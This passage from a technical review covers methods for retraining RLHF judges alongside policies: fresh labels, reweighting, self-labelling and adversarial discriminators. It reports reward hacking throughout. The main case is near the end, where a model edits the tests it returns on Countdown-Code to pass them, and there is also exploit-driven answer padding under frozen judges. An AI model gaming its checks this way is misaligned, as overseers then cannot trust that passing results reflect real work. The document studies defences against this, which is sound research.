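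A judge with fresh outside labels can therefore follow the policy quickly if the policy moves in small steps. A judge that learns from the policy's verdicts should move slowly, so that developers have time to check it against something outside the loop. In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) similarly found that the most helpful interventions in a toy loop slowed the judge or corrected it from outside.

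The exception is a judge too simple to represent what its labels measure. The policy and judge can then reinforce each other's errors even when the labels are truthful, and this happens faster if the judge learns quickly. A larger judge is then the better remedy, as it was in the ten-dimensional simulation.

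## Retraining the reward model on fresh labels

Human labels arrive in batches, so developers cannot retrain the reward model after every policy update. Iterated RLHF therefore works in rounds. In each round, the policy trains against a frozen reward model for thousands of steps, labellers compare its new answers, and developers fit a new reward model before the policy trains again.

Wolf and colleagues set out the procedure as an algorithm. It starts from a supervised model, which has learned to imitate example answers but has not yet trained against a judge. Each round then has six steps:

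1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the latest policy.
2. Have labellers mark the better answer in each pair.
3. Merge these comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discard the earlier ones.
4. Fit a new reward model to the result, starting from the same base model every time.
5. Use the new reward model alone, or combine it with earlier ones.
6. Choose a starting point for the policy, and train it against the reward with a KL penalty.

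### Origins

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of this loop on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip that showed better behaviour. The policy trained on the predicted reward while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model was refitted to every comparison collected so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

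Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward model had no information about later behaviour. In the game Pong, the policy then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented such exploits. They chose policy-gradient algorithms because these cope better with a changing reward, and they rescaled the rewards to a fixed mean and spread to keep scores comparable after each retraining.

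Wolf and colleagues credit *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) as the first to use rounds with language models. Its reward models were unreliable on high-scoring answers because the training data contained few of them. Labelling answers from better policies added more. Bai and colleagues restarted the policy from the supervised model in every round.

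### Four rounds with a gold judge

To compare the options at each step, Wolf and colleagues used a gold judge with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the standard reward model had 70 million. Each round added 1,000 comparisons and trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a KL penalty of only 0.0001, so the policy could move a long way. They ran four rounds of each configuration, with eight random seeds in all but one case. Every 300 steps, they measured the gold score on 2,000 unseen prompts and plotted it against the KL divergence from the supervised model.

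With a single round, the gold score dropped steeply at large KL divergences and turned negative beyond about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). The table shows how each option performed over the later rounds.

| Choice | Option | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only | Stays positive even at large distances |
| | Equal share from each round, fixed total | Stays positive, slightly higher than latest only |
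| | All rounds pooled | Highest, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model | Latest only | Well above round one |
| | Average of all scores, or of all weights | About the same as latest only |
| | Lowest of all scores | Close to pooled data by round four, if the reward models are larger |
| Policy start | Supervised model | Highest and most reliable |
| | Part of the way back to the previous start | Rises on average, but badly overoptimised runs do not recover |
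| | Previous policy | Average never above zero in rounds three and four |

The option that keeps only the latest comparisons gives the clearest evidence for fresh labels. In round four, its reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in round one, yet the collapse beyond 200 nats did not return. The only difference in the data was that an already optimised policy had written the answers. This configuration was run with four seeds instead of eight.

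Pooling also increases the amount of data, to 4,000 comparisons by round four. When Wolf and colleagues kept the total at 1,000 by drawing 250 comparisons from each round, the result was only slightly better than using the latest 1,000, so most of the benefit of pooling probably comes from having more data. All three options need the same 4,000 labels, so discarding old comparisons saves only the computation of fitting the reward model, which usually costs little compared with the labelling.

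Averaging reward models from different rounds did not work as well as pooling their data, probably because the average includes models that were never trained on the current kind of answer. If the round-one model overrates padded answers by two points and the round-two model scores them correctly, the average still overrates them by one. Taking the lowest score avoids this problem, but if any model scores a good answer too low, that score is the one used. With reward models of 160 million parameters, both the average and the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling.

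The policy's starting point mattered a great deal. Wolf and colleagues tested a compromise between a full restart and no restart, which interpolates between the weights of the last round's initial and final policies:

$$\pi_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ continues from the previous policy. That policy had already overoptimised and its answers had become less varied, and later rounds did not fix these problems even though the reward model had improved. A restart discards the problems along with whatever the policy had learned, but keeps what earlier rounds contributed through their comparisons. Every round then has to repeat the same optimisation, which limits how far the policy can get.

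### What four rounds leave unsolved

Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. Average scores also understate the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the reward model's scores and the gold scores to the same mean and spread, then compared their full distributions. The mismatch shrank while the policy moved towards the kind of answers in the training data, then grew again as it moved past them. This happened in all four rounds, though fastest in the first. Each retraining extends the region where the reward model is accurate, but the policy can still move outside it.

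According to the theory of performative prediction, repeated retraining converges quickly to a single stable reward model, one that further rounds leave unchanged, if two conditions hold. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, and a small change in the reward model must cause a sufficiently small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally violates the second condition. With a KL penalty of 0.0001, raising an answer's score by 0.001 multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. They stopped training their policies after 6,000 steps, well short of such an optimum, so the short training probably did more than the penalty to keep successive rounds similar.

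### The statistical fault in old comparisons

Fresh labels are expensive, so it would help to get more out of the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from what goes wrong when a reward model keeps learning from the supervised model's answers. Let $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\phi)$ be its expected loss on comparisons between answers from policy $\pi$. Old data lead to the parameters $\phi^\circ$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_0}$, but the current policy $\pi_i$ needs the parameters $\phi^*$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}$. By definition,

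$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ) \ \ge\ \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\phi^*).$$

A reward model that could represent the labellers' preferences perfectly would minimise both losses at once. A simpler model has to make some errors, and training concentrates them where the data are sparse. More comparisons from the old policy do not remove these errors, because they still include few of the answers on which the errors occur.

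The correction is to give each old comparison a weight that reflects how likely the current policy would be to produce it:

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The weight does not depend on which answer the labellers chose, since people would judge the same two answers the same way whichever policy wrote them. The weighted average loss on old comparisons estimates the loss on new ones without any new labels.

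In the length example from the previous section, answers of 100 and 300 words have the same true quality, 3, and the judge can only multiply length by a slope $w$. If 90% of the old answers have 100 words and 10% have 300, a least-squares fit gives a slope of 2 per 100 words, so the judge scores the long answers at 6. If the current policy writes 10% short and 90% long answers, the weighted fit gives a slope of 1.02 and scores the long answers at 3.07, which is nearly right. The error has moved to the short answers, which the policy now seldom writes. But the judge still scores long answers well above short ones, so the policy is still rewarded for writing longer answers. Reweighting makes the old data behave like fresh data, so fresh labels would leave the same problem with a judge this simple.

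### Importance weighting in practice

Large weights make the correction unreliable. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted fit $\tilde\phi$ to $N$ comparisons satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\tilde\phi) - \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\phi^*) \ \le\ 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as $N$ grows. In the last term, a tenfold increase in $W$ requires a hundred times as many comparisons to compensate. For text, $W$ can be enormous. If the current policy is 10% more likely than the old one to write each token of a 50-token summary, the ratio for the whole summary is 117, and for a pair of such summaries it is about 13,800. A few comparisons would then dominate the fit.

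Ackermann and colleagues used the exact weights in a small test with two-dimensional actions and a judge with only four hidden units. The policy came close to the optimum in three stages, whereas standard training stalled. For language models, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 13,800 into 1.01, so the reward model trained on nearly unweighted data.

The full method still beat standard PPO at training a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise posts. When a gold judge compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries, the win rate was 73.6%, against 62.9% for PPO, averaged over three seeds. On a chatbot task, the same base model improved only from 21.3% to 24.5%. But the method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the supervised model. In a single-seed test, this change alone raised the win rate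 from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model gave 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further, so the language experiments are weak evidence for importance weighting itself.

Reweighting also cannot add examples that are missing from the old data. If the policy has started inventing citations and no stored answer contains an invented citation, reweighting the stored answers will not train the judge to penalise them.

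### Labels from a rule

When a program can check answers, it can give the judge fresh labels at every training step. Hong and colleagues' maths experiment, described in the opening section, works this way. With a frozen reward model, the policy's MATH500 accuracy fell from 54.6% before training to about 52%, then kept falling and finished at 29.7%. With an updated reward model, it finished at 58.1%.

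Updating the reward model barely changed its accuracy on the benchmark of maths answers, which stayed near 89.7% throughout. Yet the frozen and updated judges, with nearly the same benchmark accuracy, led to policies 28 points apart. The benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, and the policy had learned to produce a kind of answer that the frozen judge overrated. The difference was visible in the average training reward, which stayed around 0.5 with the updated judge but climbed towards 1.0 with the frozen one.

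The updates worked even though the judge was never trained on the policy's own tricks. The correct answer and the rewritten wrong one in each training pair share most of their style and reasoning, so the judge can tell them apart only by checking the result against the reference answer. This probably keeps it from rewarding features unrelated to correctness.

For this policy too, co-training averaged 58.0% on the five benchmarks, only about half a point above the 57.5% from using the rule itself as the reward. When Hong and colleagues rounded the judge's scores to 0 or 1, like the rule's, the average was 57.9%. A developer with a reliable rule for checking answers can therefore use it as the reward and skip the judge. Co-training would be more useful where a rule can confirm some correct answers but misses too many others to serve as the reward.

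### Updates without new outside labels

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) get fresh comparisons without labellers or rules. They train the policy against the current judge, then pair each new answer with one from before the update and label the newer answer as better. They train the judge on these pairs, then train the policy again with the updated judge.

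The label is an assumption that holds only if the update improved the policy. To make this more likely, Shi and colleagues keep the saved version of the policy that wins most often against its predecessor, and stop if no version wins at least 60% of the time. They also drop any pair in which the newer answer scores much lower than the older one. But both the wins and the scores come from the current judge. If the policy has learned to exploit that judge, answers that exploit it pass both checks and enter the training data labeled as better.

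In their experiments this did not happen, or not enough to outweigh the benefits. The policy and judge each had 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers and adjusts the result for length, the policy's win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1% after two policy updates with one judge update in between. Three updates against a frozen judge reached 47.2%, although they used more prompts. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, the co-trained policy scored 38.4% and the frozen-judge policy 34.7%, but the co-trained policy's answers were about 19% longer, which may have influenced GPT-4.

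The judge improved from 84.7% to 87.0% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 9 points, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 1 point and safety stayed the same. Shi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the policy's initial strength in reasoning, which made its new answers more reliable examples. Training the judge only on pairs of newer and older answers made it slightly worse, and mixing in comparisons scored by the original judge worked best.

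*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on the reward model's own scores. Its method, SAVE, adds an output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score clearly above this prediction become positive examples, and answers that score clearly below it become negative ones. Training then pushes the two groups further apart.

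SAVE raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter judge on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% with one policy and to 76.7% with a weaker one. Further training on an existing set of comparisons, without a policy, raised it to 76.4%. Using the policy's own answers therefore added less than one point.

The method is also fragile. In one variant, Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted average with the actual average score of the sampled answers, which the prediction estimates, and accuracy fell to about 69%. One possible reason is that some answers in a group nearly always score above the group's average and others below it, so the judge has to separate answers even when all are equally good. A predicted average can instead lie above or below the whole group, in which case SAVE skips the prompt.

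SAVE can make a mostly accurate judge more consistent, but it has no information with which to reverse a confident mistake. If the judge overrates an answer, the answer is likely to score above the predicted average, so it becomes a positive example and its score rises further. The labels therefore only partly fit Wang and colleagues' description of training as a contest in which the policy finds the judge's errors and the judge corrects them. In the error model of the previous section, any bias accumulates when there are no outside labels ($q = 0$), as in both SAVE and the method of Shi and colleagues. Two policy updates are too few to test this, and Shi and colleagues warn that unlimited iteration may lead to overoptimisation.

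SAVE also provides evidence for restarting the policy. On AlpacaEval 2, the stronger policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 51.7% when trained with the original judge and 53.3% when trained alongside the changing judge. A new policy trained from the beginning against the finished judge reached 54.2%.

### Why retraining helps in one experiment and fails in another

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation shrinks from round to round. In a simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, retraining the judge did not stop the policy from drifting away from the best answer. The two training loops have almost no settings in common.

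| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Language model with 70 or 160 million parameters | Network with about 1,400 parameters |
| Judge's start in each round | Same base model | Previous judge |
| Labels | Comparisons by the gold judge that also measures success | Exact true quality |
| Data kept in the best case | All 4,000 comparisons | All 20,000 samples |
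| Data kept in the standard case | Depends on the option | Last 50 samples |
| Policy's start in each round | Supervised model, in the best case | Previous policy |
| Rounds | 4 long ones | 4,000 short ones |

Label quality cannot explain the disagreement, because the simulation collapsed with perfect labels. Gauthier and colleagues show the same result in a simpler case with 50 dimensions, where only three affect true quality. The judge was linear and learned only from the exact quality of the latest answer. The policy increasingly used the 47 irrelevant dimensions, and true quality fell while the judge's score was high.

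The amount of history the judge keeps explains more. The simulation produced five new samples per round for 4,000 rounds, so the last 50 samples cover only ten rounds. Gauthier and colleagues also tried keeping only the latest sample and keeping the last 500, but keeping 500 did not reliably prevent collapse. Those 500 samples come from the last 100 rounds, when the policy was producing points close together. From such data the judge can learn how good the current answers are, but little about which direction would improve them. When the judge kept all 20,000 samples, including those from when the policy was nearer the target, the policy came close to the optimum.

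The judge in that successful run was the same small network that had failed with short windows, so it had enough capacity to guide the policy but not to stay accurate about regions that had dropped out of its data. The larger network, with about 69,000 parameters, largely avoided the drift while keeping only 50 samples. The experiments of Wolf and colleagues show a similar trade-off, with larger reward models helping most in the configurations that did not pool the data. A developer can thus compensate for a short window with a larger judge, or for a small judge with a longer window, if the judge can represent the labels reasonably well. The linear judge could not represent them well, and Gauthier and colleagues prove that an idealised version of its loop has a fixed point where quality is poor.

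Hong and colleagues' maths experiment fits this account. Its judge trained only on the latest batch and its policy never restarted, but training did not collapse. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters, had already been trained on 58,700 labelled answers, and was given the reference answer. Its task was to check whether two results match, which a model of that size can represent well.

Wolf and colleagues' loop that most resembles the simulation also failed. It continued from the previous policy and kept the number of comparisons fixed, and its gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Restarting the policy may therefore be as important as collecting fresh labels. A policy that continues from its previous state keeps its narrowed range of answers, so labellers have to choose between nearly identical answers and the judge learns little from their choices. A restarted policy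 produces ordinary answers again on its way to the new optimum, and a judge trained on pooled data has labels for both those answers and the exploits of earlier rounds.

Neither experiment tests labels with systematic errors. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge both supplied the labels and measured the outcome, so every additional comparison moved the reward model towards the measure of success. If human labellers consistently overrated confident answers, for example, pooling four rounds of their comparisons would teach the reward model that preference more accurately. Its scores would come to match the labellers' choices while true quality fell.

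## Training the judge to tell the policy's output from expert output

Retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons requires a person or a rule to grade the newest answers. A discriminator needs only a label for whether the expert or the policy wrote each answer, which the training program can assign automatically. The expert's answers supply the information about quality, and developers can collect them once, so the judge can retrain at every step without anyone grading new answers. However, the training loop becomes an adversarial game like a GAN, with the same tendency to cycle.

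### Learning a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. Many rewards would do. If every answer earned the same reward, for example, any behaviour would be optimal, including the expert's. Maximum-entropy IRL narrows the choice by assuming that the expert's probability of writing an answer rises exponentially with its reward. With a reference policy, this is the closed form from the opening section:

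$$p_\phi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\phi(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Training then looks for the $\phi$ that makes the expert's recorded answers most probable. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the gradient for language models. The log-probability of an expert answer contains $r_\phi/\beta$ and $-\log Z_\phi$, and the gradient of $\log Z_\phi$ is the average of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi/\beta$ over answers drawn from $p_\phi$. The full gradient is therefore

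$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big).$$

Each IRL step raises the reward $r_\phi$ for expert answers and lowers it for answers that the best policy under the current reward would write. To sample those answers, developers train a policy against $r_\phi$. IRL is therefore a form of co-training, with the reward and the policy each trained on the other's output.

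Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that this loop is a GAN whose discriminator has a particular form. Let $D(x,y)$ be the discriminator's probability that the expert wrote $y$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the current policy's probability of writing it. The discriminator computes

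$$D_\phi(x,y) = \frac{p_\phi(y \mid x)}{p_\phi(y \mid x) + q(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the policy's reward is $\beta\log\frac{D_\phi}{1-D_\phi}$. This equals $\beta(\log p_\phi - \log q)$, and its average over the policy's answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\log Z_\phi(x).$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so fooling the discriminator is the same as maximising the learned reward with a KL penalty. Finn and colleagues use no reference policy, so their version has an entropy bonus instead. They show that the discriminator's classification loss has the same gradient as the IRL objective when $Z$ is also fitted.

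In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) worked out which policy comes out of such a procedure. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$, the distribution of situations and actions that it produces. If a whole answer counts as one action, this is just the distribution of answers. Running IRL and then reinforcement learning gives the policy that minimises

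$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\mathrm{expert}}),$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\psi^*$ measures the mismatch with the expert. The form of $\psi^*$ depends on how the developers regularise the reward:

- With no regularisation, the policy must match the expert's data exactly. In a large environment this would forbid everything that the recorded sample happens to lack.
- If the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, the policy only has to match the expert on those features. This scales well, but the policy may imitate badly if the features miss something important.
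- With GAIL's regulariser, $\psi^*$ is the objective of a discriminator, which finds the relevant differences itself.

Supervised training on the expert's answers would be simpler, but it fails differently from adversarial training when the policy is too limited to reproduce everything the expert does. Finn and colleagues explain that maximising likelihood makes such a policy cover all of the expert's behaviour, even if some of its outputs then fall between two kinds of good answer and are neither. Adversarial training favours outputs that could pass for the expert's, but with less variety.

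### Why the best discriminator becomes uninformative

For one answer with probability $p$ under the expert and $q$ under the policy, the discriminator maximises $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative $p/D - q/(1-D)$ to zero gives

$$D^* = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

When the policy matches the expert, $p = q$ and $D^* = \tfrac12$ for every answer, so every answer earns the same reward and the policy has nothing left to learn from it. Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $2\,D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q) - 2\log 2$, where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes that this result requires a discriminator of unlimited capacity. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, prove that the optimum is also an exact match when one language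 model is both policy and discriminator. Their proof does not show that training reaches this optimum.

The match is a fixed point because the reward is constant there. As the policy approaches it, the differences in reward shrink while the noise remains. Suppose the policy writes one kind of answer 10% too often. The best discriminator gives that kind of answer a score of 0.476, only 0.024 below neutral. If the policy's reward is a single yes-or-no verdict drawn with that probability, about 440 verdicts are needed to reduce the sampling error to the size of that difference. GRPO often makes this worse by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, which enlarges small differences whether or not they are real.

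The signal also disappears when the policy's answers are so unlike the expert's that the discriminator always classifies them correctly. $D^*$ is then close to 0 for all of them, and better attempts receive no more reward than worse ones. A discriminator that outputs a probability is therefore most useful while the policy is neither too far from the expert nor too close.

Once the policy matches the expert, a discriminator scores everything alike, so it can't serve as a reward model for another policy. The form used by Finn and colleagues avoids this problem. Its discriminator is optimal when $p_\phi$ equals the expert's distribution, whatever the policy does, so the learned reward remains informative even after the policy matches the expert. They suggest that a target independent of the policy could also make training more stable. However, the formula needs the exact probability that the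 policy writes a given answer. For a model that reasons before answering, computing this would mean summing over the vast number of reasoning traces that could lead to the answer, which is impractical. The discriminators in the language-model experiments below take only text as input.

### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the discriminator stops learning. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small student model to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's answers because its probabilities aren't available. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an added output that gives a score. It trains with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of teacher and student answers to the same prompt, always treating the teacher's answer as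 the preferred one. The student trains with GRPO, using the discriminator's score as its reward.

For the frozen version, Chi and colleagues first trained the student to copy the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then trained a discriminator on that student's answers for two passes, froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student began reward hacking, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers to the test prompts averaged 329. They saw no reward hacking when the discriminator kept learning, and they describe that training as stable for thousands of steps. Their standard run has about 2,400 steps, of which a third are warm-up and about 1,600 are adversarial.

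The co-trained students also drifted a little in the same direction. The 7-billion-parameter student's answers to those prompts grew from 345 tokens before training to 414 after. Chi and colleagues reported the checkpoint that GPT-4o scored highest among those with an acceptable answer length. Co-training clearly prevented runaway growth, but a developer who copies the method should still monitor answer length.

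With GPT-4o as the grader, the same student scored 50.8 after GAD training, compared with 49.2 after supervised training and 48.7 before either. Human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison.

Freezing the discriminator does less damage when it supplies only part of the reward. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds a discriminator's scores for individual stretches of reasoning to a reward for the correct final answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.3% with the final-answer reward alone, 58.6% with a fixed discriminator and 61.3% with a co-trained one. The discriminator also earns reward when its scores agree with whether the final answer is correct, so it learns partly from the reference answers.

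### Starting close enough

Before adversarial training began, Chi and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's answers and the discriminator on pairs from the same data. Leaving out either part of this warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score.

| Training | Score on the main test set | Average on three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
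| No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Supervised training only | 49.2 | 48.3 |

If the student has no warm-up, its answers are easy to tell from the teacher's, so the discriminator separates them without learning much about quality. The same lack of overlap between real and generated outputs removes the damping in a GAN. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, the student starts training on poor feedback. It ended up slightly worse in that case than with supervised training alone. These differences are small, and Chi and colleagues report them without error bars.

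Replacing the 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Larger reward models usually helped in the experiments with labels, but a discriminator can use extra capacity to find more ways of recognising the student, many of them unrelated to quality.

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) keep the policy and discriminator balanced during the run as well. They train the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, then update it only when its accuracy on the latest answers falls below 80%. The two-time-scale theory would allow the judge to learn much faster than the policy, but only if the judge has a best response to converge to, and a discriminator that can perfectly separate the policy's output from expert output may keep growing more confident.

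### Comparing pairs and allowing ties

Cai and colleagues address the weakening of the training signal as the policy's answers approach the expert's. Their method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation), uses one language model as both policy and judge. The judge, which they call a critic, sees a question with two unlabelled answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then either tries to pick the expert's answer or declares a tie. For mathematics, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

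If the critic has probability $c$ of picking correctly, its expected reward for a pick is $c$, so it does better to declare a tie whenever $c < 0.55$. Once the policy matches the expert, $c = 0.5$, so the critic should always declare a tie, and the policy receives a reward of 0.6 each time. Without ties, the critic would have to guess, and equally good answers would receive 0 or 1 at random. Ties remove this noise, though they don't make the critic more informative when the policy matches the expert. They also prevent the policy from learning from differences that the critic would judge correctly less than 55% of the time.

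Showing the critic the expert's answer alongside the policy's also helps, because the question's difficulty affects both answers and largely cancels out. A critic that sees only one answer has to estimate how good an expert's answer to that question would be. GAD gets some of this benefit from its Bradley-Terry loss. Replacing that loss with one that classifies each answer separately lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score by a point.

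Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RARO solved 54.4% of problems, close to the 57.7% it reached when a program checked its answers. Supervised training reached 40.7%. The gap was wider on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, where RARO reached 41.3% and training with an answer-checking program reached 50.9%.

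The DeepMath result is weaker evidence about learning from demonstrations than it may seem, because Cai and colleagues removed the worked reasoning from the expert data and kept the reference answers. A correct final answer from the policy is then hard to distinguish from the expert's, so training the policy to pass for the expert is nearly the same as training it to be correct. Poetry lacks this shortcut because a poem has no single correct answer. On poetry, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO beat the original human poem in 25% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, compared with 5.9% after supervised training.

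Removing one part of the method at a time shows what each contributes. The table gives the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath.

| Part removed | Accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | Ties settle at about 70% of verdicts after 150 steps |
| Shared model for policy and critic | 39.4% | Lower accuracy |
| Tie option | 38.6% | Lower accuracy |
| Pairwise comparison | 36.9% | The policy's reward varies widely |
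| Critic's reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declares a tie |
| Replay buffer | 35.4% | The critic's reward oscillates after about 300 steps, then it declares only ties |

The choice of test problems alone gives each figure a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the drops of two or three points for the shared model and the tie option could be chance. The drop of nearly six points without the replay buffer is more convincing, and it leaves the policy no better than supervised training, which reached 35.7%.

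Two of these failures end with a critic that always outputs a tie, a bad fixed point that GRPO makes hard to leave. When all the critic's sampled verdicts are ties, they all receive a reward of 0.55, so none scores above the group's average and the critic doesn't change. The policy's rewards are also all equal, and both training curves would look stable.

When training works, the critic remains useful because the policy hasn't matched the expert. Cai and colleagues had their 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then had the critic pick one through a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy to 68.4%, from 57.8% with a single answer.

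### Replaying old answers

A replay buffer addresses cycling. Without one, the judge trains only on the policy's current answers and can lose its ability to tell earlier ones from expert output, so the policy can return to an old strategy. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the policy rotated through a fixed set of strategies, each of which the judge failed to detect for a while. In the full method, half of the judge's comparisons use current answers and half use answers from the buffer, which stores all past ones.

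The one-parameter Dirac-GAN shows how old answers can supply damping. Let half of the judge's generated data come from a buffer that holds earlier outputs of 1 and $-1$ in equal numbers. Any slope misjudges one of these two, and a steeper slope misjudges it more confidently. The Jacobian becomes

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac14 & -\tfrac18 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about $-0.06 \pm 0.35i$. The real part is negative, so the pair spirals inwards where it previously circled forever.

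Replay also biases the judge, because it compares the expert with a blend of the old and new policies. Suppose the expert writes brief answers half the time, and the policy used to write them 90% of the time but now matches the expert. If old answers make up half of the blend, 70% of the blend is brief, so the best discriminator scores brief answers at $0.5/(0.5+0.7) = 0.42$ and other answers at 0.63. The policy is still rewarded for writing fewer brief answers and will overshoot. The bias fades as newer answers fill the buffer.

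Damani and colleagues limit this problem by keeping two buffers and drawing equally from both. One holds the most recent answers, and the other holds a random sample of all answers so far.

### Gating the reward with a verifier

A discriminator rewards resemblance to the expert, which isn't the same as success. Damani and colleagues combine it with an automatic check in a method called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). The reward is a product:

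$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes the check}]\cdot D(x,y).$$

Only answers that pass the check get a reward, however human the others look, and the reward is larger if the answer resembles the demonstrations. The discriminator trains only on passing answers, so it can't tell the policy's answers from the demonstrations by using failures that the check already catches.

The choice of $D$ itself as the second factor matters. With $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, the reward that links GANs to IRL, a correct answer with $D = 0.1$ would earn $-2.2$ and a wrong one 0, so the policy would learn to fail. That reward is also unbounded, which makes gradient estimates noisy. With an optimal discriminator, the expected reward under $D$ is

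$$\alpha\Big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\,\Delta(\rho,\pi)\Big), \qquad \Delta(\rho,\pi) = \sum_z \frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of answers that pass, $\rho$ is the distribution of demonstrations and $\pi$ is the distribution of the policy's passing answers. The second factor is never negative, so passing more often never lowers the reward.

The clearest test uses Countdown-Code, a version of the number puzzle in which the model returns both its solution and the file of tests that checks it, so it can pass by editing the tests. Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. When passing the returned tests was the only reward, the model hacked more than 96% of the time, whether the KL penalty was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles truly solved rose from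 20% to 60%.

The KL penalty failed because it adds up differences token by token, and an edited test file can share most of its tokens with an unedited one. The discriminator scores the whole output, so a small edit that reveals tampering is enough to lower the score.

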